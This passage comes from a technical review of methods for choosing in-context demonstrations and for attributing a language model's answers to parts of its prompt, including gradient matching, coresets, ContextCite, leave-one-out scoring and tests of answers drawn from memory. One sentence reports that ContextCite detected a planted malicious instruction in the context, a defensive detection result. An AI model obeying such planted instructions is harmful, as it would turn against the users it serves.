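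A subset that was good enough for general requests could still leave out useful examples. After training on the 10% of WizardLM chosen by influence, Llama scored 52.8% on the maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 55.4% after training on the full dataset. Mistral scored 29.4% with the subset and 32.4% with the full dataset. On Alpaca-GPT4, both models did better at maths with the subset.

### Choosing demonstrations by their training gradients

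The gradient-matching method described with LENS works in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues assume that fine-tuning and in-context learning need similar data, so they use training gradients to choose demonstrations for long prompts.

They train only the embeddings that stand in for the demonstrations, z, for ten passes through the data, and leave the model's weights frozen. For each example, they record the gradient of the loss with respect to z before training and after each pass. G(x, y) joins these 11 gradients into one long vector. The method then looks for a set D of n examples that minimises:

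```
‖ average of G over the full training set − average of G over D ‖
```

A greedy search adds one example at a time and then tries up to 32 swaps.

Gradient matching favours subsets that preserve the proportions of the training set, and a very small subset can do this while leaving out a rare label. Suppose the gradients of a and a2 are both (1, 0), b's is (0, 1), and c's is (0, 0) because the model already recognises junk. The average over all four is (0.5, 0.25). The redundant pair {a, a2} averages (1, 0), which is 0.56 away, so it is not selected. But {a, b} and {a, c} are both 0.25 away, so the objective ranks them equally even though only {a, b} is sufficient.

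The method is better suited to larger sets. The scores are averages over nine datasets with up to 128 demonstrations. "Best of five" is the one of five random sets that worked best on a smaller model.

| Demonstrations | Llama3-70B, % | Qwen2.5-72B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Best of five random sets | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| Clustered by sentence embedding | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Gradient matching | 58.9 | 58.1 |

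MNLI accounts for a large share of the gain. Without it, the advantage over random selection falls from 4.8 to 3.6 points on Llama and from 4.9 to 3.1 on Qwen. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the objective and chose sets with badly mismatched gradients, performance fell, often far below that of random sets.

Gradient matching mattered less in very long prompts. With 1,024 demonstrations, its lead on Qwen was 3.9 points on MNLI, 1.5 on the commonsense task HellaSwag, and less than 0.2 on two semantic parsing tasks. Accuracy on MNLI also fell to 58.9%, from 77.3% with 128 demonstrations.

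Choosing 128 of the 50,000 examples in MNLI took nearly four hours, mostly on eight GPUs, but the selection happens only once because every query uses the same set.

### A direct test of the shared-data assumption

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the sets that worked well as demonstrations worked well for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the 128 examples that each selection method chose, then compared the tuned model's loss on new inputs with the accuracy that the same examples gave as demonstrations. Sets that worked better for one purpose tended to work better for the other, especially on open-ended tasks such as writing code.

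This comparison avoids the main problem with FEEDER's comparison because every set was the same size and every model got 1,000 updates, using 128 examples per batch and 1,000 passes.

The correlation may still depend heavily on a few very poor sets. One selection method chose demonstrations with badly skewed labels on SST-5 and HellaSwag, which would hurt both training and prompting. A correlation that includes such sets doesn't show that the best training set is also the best prompt.

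Zhang and colleagues used prefix-tuning, which keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a set of vectors that act like extra context. This is closer to adding demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning is, so the result might not hold when training changes all of the weights.

### A coreset as a set of practice queries

A pruning method designed for training data can help with prompts even if the examples it keeps are poor demonstrations. *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods for pruning image-classification data to models that take both images and text. Its method, CoDR, groups the pool into clusters and keeps a larger share of the examples in clusters that are internally varied and far from the others. It repeats this until the remaining subset, called a coreset, is small enough. A coreset of about 50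 examples worked best for captioning and answering questions about images, and one of about 300 worked best for identifying 120 dog breeds.

CoDR then uses the coreset as practice queries. It tries every example s in the full pool as a single demonstration for every coreset example q*, and records the result as C(q*, s). For a new query q, it estimates how useful s will be from its results on similar practice queries:

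```
estimate(q, s) = sum of sim(q, q*) · C(q*, s) / sum of sim(q, q*)
```

Both sums run over the coreset. The examples with the highest estimates become the demonstrations, whether or not they belong to the coreset.

Wang and colleagues compared this with taking demonstrations directly from the coreset. The table shows results with four demonstrations. Captioning uses CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and the other tasks use percentage accuracy.

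| Model and task | Random, full pool | Random, coreset | Most similar, coreset | CoDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 95.2 | 78.3 | 97.8 | 104.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 49.0 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, dog breeds | 34.4 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| Idefics, captions | 112.7 | 117.2 | 113.2 | 117.5 |
| Idefics, questions | 66.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Idefics, dog breeds | 44.9 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 66.3 |

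Random examples from the coreset did worse than random examples from the full pool in four of the six comparisons Wang and colleagues report, although they write that the coreset examples did better. Using the coreset to guide a search of the full pool worked best in all six.

The complex pruning rule added little. When Wang and colleagues instead built the coreset from the examples nearest the cluster centres, every score stayed within 3.2 points of CoDR's.

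CoDR retrieves quickly once the practice results are ready, but collecting them takes one model call for every pair of coreset and pool examples. A coreset of 300 and a pool of 10,000 would need three million calls. CoDR also scores each demonstration separately, so it may choose several that are redundant.

### When one subset can serve both uses

Using the same subset for fine-tuning and prompting makes the most sense when the subset is fairly large and representative, like the 128 examples in Zhang and colleagues' test. Such a subset can preserve the mix of labels and cover the main kinds of input, which helps with both uses. A FEEDER subset with at least half of the pool might also be large enough, but the fine-tuning results do not show that it is better than a random half.

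A minimal prompt set is much less likely to be suitable for fine-tuning. LENS usually returns eight demonstrations, while 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 is about 5,200 training examples. A model can pick up which codes a shop uses from two messages while they are in its prompt. Training on the same two messages might teach it the codes but not which messages they apply to.

Sharing also becomes more complicated when a model will be both tuned and prompted. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trains four open models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing, with demonstrations in the context of each training example. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from closely related ones later. Models trained with similar demonstrations did worse on inputs with no close match, and were more likely to copy labels from the prompt. Varying the similarity, both within each prompt and between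 batches, made the models reliable with or without closely related demonstrations. The way training examples are grouped can therefore matter, as well as which examples are in the subset.

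## Leave-one-out tests of which examples an answer used

Examples can be enough for a right answer even if the model did not use them. Suppose the shop's prompt contains both billing complaints, a and a2, and the model correctly codes a new complaint as F7. Either example alone would have been enough, so the correct answer doesn't show whether the model took the code from a, a2 or both. We can also ask which example caused a wrong answer. When the model marks a terse fault report as spam, the prompt is not sufficient for that message, but we may still want to know that c, the advertisement, caused the mistake.

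Context attribution scores each part of a prompt by its effect on a given output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts that cause a statement from those that support it. A passage can support an answer that the model would have given without it, or cause an answer that the passage contradicts if the model extracts the wrong information from it. Most of the tests below concern retrieved passages or sentences in a document, not demonstrations.

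### The leave-one-out score

Let C be the prompt's examples or passages, Q the query and R the answer the model gave. The leave-one-out score of part i is the drop in the answer's log-probability when i is removed:

```
LOO(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)
```

If removing b lowers the probability of R2 from 0.8 to 0.1, b scores log 8, or about 2.1. A negative score means the answer becomes more likely without the example. The model only computes the probability of the original answer and doesn't write a new one, so the test needs access to the model's output probabilities.

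A high score, like a high InfoScore in LENS, doesn't mean that any answer has changed, so it doesn't show that an example is necessary in the yes-or-no sense.

Redundancy is a problem here too. These are invented probabilities for the new billing complaint, starting with all four of the shop's examples in the prompt.

| Removed | Probability of F7 | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | – |
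| a | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| a2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| a and a2 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

Both billing examples score close to zero, like the two irrelevant ones, although the model needs one of the billing examples. Removing examples in pairs would reveal this, but a prompt with 32 demonstrations has 496 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a code that three examples share.

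### ContextCite's sparse surrogate

ContextCite removes many parts at once and estimates their separate effects from the results:

1. Make random versions of the prompt, keeping or dropping each part with equal probability.
2. Run the model on each version and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
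4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the log-odds from the parts present.

The surrogate has one weight w for each of the d parts, and v is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is not:

```
log-odds of R ≈ b0 + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd
```

The weights are the attribution scores. ContextCite fits them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The resulting sparse surrogate suits answers that depend on only a few parts. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of parts that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

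Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs per response, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the response's probability. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B's scores on two question-answering datasets improved when it answered again with only the highest-scoring sentences. This tests whether the selected sentences are sufficient, but it doesn't test in-context examples.

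The surrogate handles two redundant examples better than leave-one-out does, because about a quarter of the random prompts lack both. With the probabilities in the table, and before LASSO shrinks the weights, a and a2 each get a weight of 2.2. These weights show that both examples matter, but the surrogate also predicts that removing just one of them from the full prompt would lower the log-odds by 2.2, when the actual drop is 0.2.

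Each extra copy roughly halves the weights, so ten interchangeable examples would each get less than 0.01. The chance that at least one of 32 random prompts would omit all ten is also only about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail in such cases, and suggest checking its predictions on random prompts that were not used to fit it.

### Answers from the passages or from memory

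A model may also answer from what it learned in training, even when the prompt contains the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by changing facts instead of deleting them. After the model answered a question with five retrieved passages in its prompt, the researchers picked a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had followed the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

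For example, when they changed the passages to say that the first iPhone came out in 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When they changed the date the passages gave for the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model still answered 1037 and cited the passages as its source.

Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 gave between 1.2% and 15.7% of their answers from memory, partly because some of the false values were implausible. When the false dates were only two to five years off, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. An early version of the test left the original value in some passage titles, which inflated the same model's rate to 18.7%. A test of this kind must therefore change every copy of the information.

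Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could identify which answers came from memory rather than the passages. They report AUROC, the chance that the scores correctly identify the answer from memory in a random pair with one answer of each kind. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, largest drop for any passage | 0.541 to 0.667 over six models |
| ContextCite, 64 runs per answer | 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B |
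| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value, with and without all passages | 0.697 to 0.877 over six models |

ContextCite's result is indistinguishable from guessing, with a 95% interval of 0.413 to 0.605. On the same model, leave-one-out scored 0.541. The highest figures for the other two methods come from the smallest model and are imprecise because that model gave only six answers from memory.

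Abbas and colleagues think deletion works poorly because it removes support for every possible value at once and doesn't make the model choose between them. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same value, the answer's probability hardly falls, whichever source the model originally used. The better-performing measure also has a weakness, since it mostly detects what the model knows. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

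This comparison tests the methods on separating memory from context, which they were not designed to do. The altered passages also can't show which passage the model used, because they all contain the same false value. Changing one passage at a time could help. In the shop, we could change the label on example a from F7 to K4 and leave a2 alone. If the model answered K4, it would have followed example a. But the two examples would then conflict, and the model might choose between them differently from how it used them when they agreed.

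### When the model already knows the material

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) controlled the models' knowledge directly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and comparing them before and after. Each of the 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six segments of text, three from those documents and three from documents not used in the fine-tuning.

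They tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods: AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. A good method should find segments that are both sufficient and necessary, which they measure for the k highest-scoring segments:

```
gain        = accuracy with all segments − accuracy with none
sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / gain
necessity   = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / gain
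```

The two measures can differ widely. On Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, the segment that TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86% of the gain on its own, but removing it from the full context lost only 25%. The top three recovered all of the gain, and removing them lost 44%. The remaining segments evidently contained much of the same information, which is unsurprising because Trinh and colleagues retrieved all six with a search query that included the right answer.

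On Llama-3-8B, small differences between methods mean little. For three of the four methods, every sufficiency and necessity score is a multiple of one-eighth, which could happen if the full context had added only eight correct answers.

Fine-tuning changed which segments the methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability also tended to fall, which is expected if the model can now answer without the text. But fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, so new knowledge may not explain all of the disagreement.

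Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each segment as information the model got from the prompt or as knowledge already in its weights. The best accuracy was 52%, against 50% for guessing. I think this is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. The label counted as correct depended only on which collection a segment came from, so it could be wrong if the model used a familiar segment from the prompt or didn't use an unfamiliar one. The adapted methods also treated a low score as a sign of prior knowledge, but irrelevant segments score low too.

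### Estimating all the scores with fewer model calls

Computing every leave-one-out score takes one model call for each part, plus one for the full prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with approximations such as using a smaller model in place of the one under study, but smaller models give less faithful scores.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with a proven limit on its error. The method can partly remove each part of the prompt by reducing the model's attention to it. The output then changes smoothly with n removal weights, one for each part, so a Taylor series can approximate it near the full prompt. Ordinary backpropagation gives the first-order effect of every part at once. To estimate the higher-order terms, the algorithm measures how these effects change in several random directions. It then computes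 exactly the scores that look hardest to estimate.

The guarantee has two settings, ε for accuracy and δ for the chance of failure:

```
error       ≤ ε · α   for all n parts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ
model calls = O( min{ n, (√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε } )
```

For a fixed accuracy, the number of calls to the model stops growing once the prompt is long enough. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chance of failure, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

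The error limit assumes stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Here, the r-th term must be at most α/4^r in size, so the second is at most α/16 and the third at most α/64. A model whose answer depends on complicated interactions among many parts could need a large α, which would weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't help with prompts of ordinary length. With the constants in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm would need about 19,500 calls, so testing each part directly takes fewer calls for any prompt with fewer parts than that. Each of the algorithm's calls also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

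The method may need far fewer calls in practice. Liaw and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short news items, one of which gave the colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. They tested that item directly and used eight random directions for the other 11. The estimates varied less than those of an earlier technique, and the first four orders of the Taylor series shrank as stability requires. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that testing all 12 items directly might be faster.

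Even perfect estimates would not solve the redundancy problem. The exact scores for a and a2 are both 0.02, so a better algorithm would only compute the same unhelpful scores faster.

### Applying these results to demonstrations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attributing an answer to demonstrations is a special case of context attribution, so the same calculations apply. The accuracy figures may not carry over, because a passage often contains a fact that no other passage has, while dozens of demonstrations may illustrate the same label. Useful demonstrations should therefore get near-zero scores more often than useful passages do.

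Memory should cause less trouble when the demonstrations contain something the model can't already know. An answer of F7, for instance, must come from the prompt, whereas "spam" could come from c or from the model's general knowledge. If the model is confident in "spam" without c, c will score low.

A leave-one-out test can also miss a demonstration's influence when the response includes a worked solution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age follows from the birth year, so removing the source of the birth date hardly changes the probability of the second statement if the first is kept. Similarly, a demonstration might teach the model the method used in its reasoning but score near zero on the final answer, because the test holds the written reasoning fixed. Scoring the whole response avoids this, but then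 the score also reflects the demonstration's effect on wording.

Abbas and colleagues found that the share of answers Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory rose from 5.4% with no demonstrations to 12.6% with four. The demonstrations showed the model how to cite passages, and the researchers suggest that this led it to produce more cited claims, including more from memory.

*TICDA* (2026) measures the influence of single demonstrations in models that predict from tabular data. It slightly changes the weight of one demonstration in a simple surrogate and calculates the effect on the error. It can also use a demonstration as its own query, which helps find labels that the rest of the context doesn't support.

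### Which parts of a demonstration matter

Removing a demonstration takes away its input, its label and an instance of the format at once. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed these separately. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts usually had 16 demonstrations.

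They used each model in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points lower for nearly all models |
| Inputs replaced with unrelated sentences | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
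| Labels replaced with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only inputs or only labels | about the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues conclude that in-context examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the model relies on its training to match inputs with labels. An example could then be necessary for reasons mostly unrelated to whether its label is correct.

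Random labels are a mild test, however, because in a task with two labels, about half of them will still be correct. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it was still better than with no demonstrations. The effect also varies between tasks, which an average doesn't show. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Li and Qiu also found that correct labels mattered much more for examples selected by LENS than for randomly chosen ones.

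Several later studies swapped the labels and checked whether the model followed the new rule. The results conflict:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) exchanged labels such as "hate" and "non-hate". All the models it tested learned the swapped labels to some extent, including two with little more than a billion parameters that had gained almost nothing from correct ones.
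- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no". Demonstrations alone worked very poorly, as Kossen and colleagues had found in 2023, and fine-tuning did much better.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot reverse the meanings of their labels.

Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023) cites two other 2023 studies in which the effect of changing labels depended on model size.

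Swapped labels are harder than new ones because the model has to override a word's ordinary meaning. The shop's codes have no ordinary meaning, so if the labels on a and b were swapped, nothing would favor the original codes. For a task like this, a demonstration mainly provides the pairing of input and label.

### Reliance on pretraining data

A model's ability to use demonstrations comes from pretraining. Han and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that support this ability in OPT-6.7B, searching 2.5 million texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of the model's pretraining data.

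For each of six classification tasks, the researchers computed the gradient that would make the model better at answering with demonstrations in its prompt. They then chose the 400 pretraining texts whose gradients pointed in the most similar direction, trained a copy of the model on them, and repeated the search with the updated gradient. After up to five rounds, they had at most 2,000 texts.

On four of the six tasks, one pass of extra training on these texts improved accuracy more than training on the same number of random texts. The largest difference was in spam detection, where accuracy was 64.7% with the selected texts and 46.6% with random ones. On SST-2, the figures were 83.2% and 75.9%. Most tasks showed no improvement without demonstrations, so the extra training seems to have helped the model use demonstrations rather than taught it the tasks.

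Some of the reported gains may be overstated, because Han and colleagues reported results for whichever number of rounds worked best. In spam detection, the original model scored only 45.1%, worse than random guessing between two labels, so part of the improvement could come from correcting a bias towards one label.

The selected texts were no closer in subject or style to the tasks than random texts. They contained more rare words, and their earlier parts helped less than usual in predicting what came next. Han and colleagues suggest that such texts force the model to work out which parts of a long context are relevant, a skill it also needs for a prompt full of examples. This evidence is correlational, since they did not build new texts with these properties and train a model on them.

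The experiment does not show that the texts are sufficient or necessary for in-context learning, because OPT had learned from its full pretraining data before the extra training began. A test of sufficiency would train a new model on the selected texts alone, and with only 2,000 texts that model would almost certainly fail. To test necessity, a new model would be trained on everything else. It would probably do about as well as the original, because so many other texts could teach the same skill.

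Leave-one-out also takes far more compute for pretraining data than for prompts, because properly removing a text means retraining the model. Liaw and colleagues built their algorithm on a 2026 method by Sam Gunn that predicts the effect of removing training examples. Under the same kind of stability assumption, the number of training runs Gunn's method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of removals to predict. But most researchers can't afford even a few complete training runs of a large language model.
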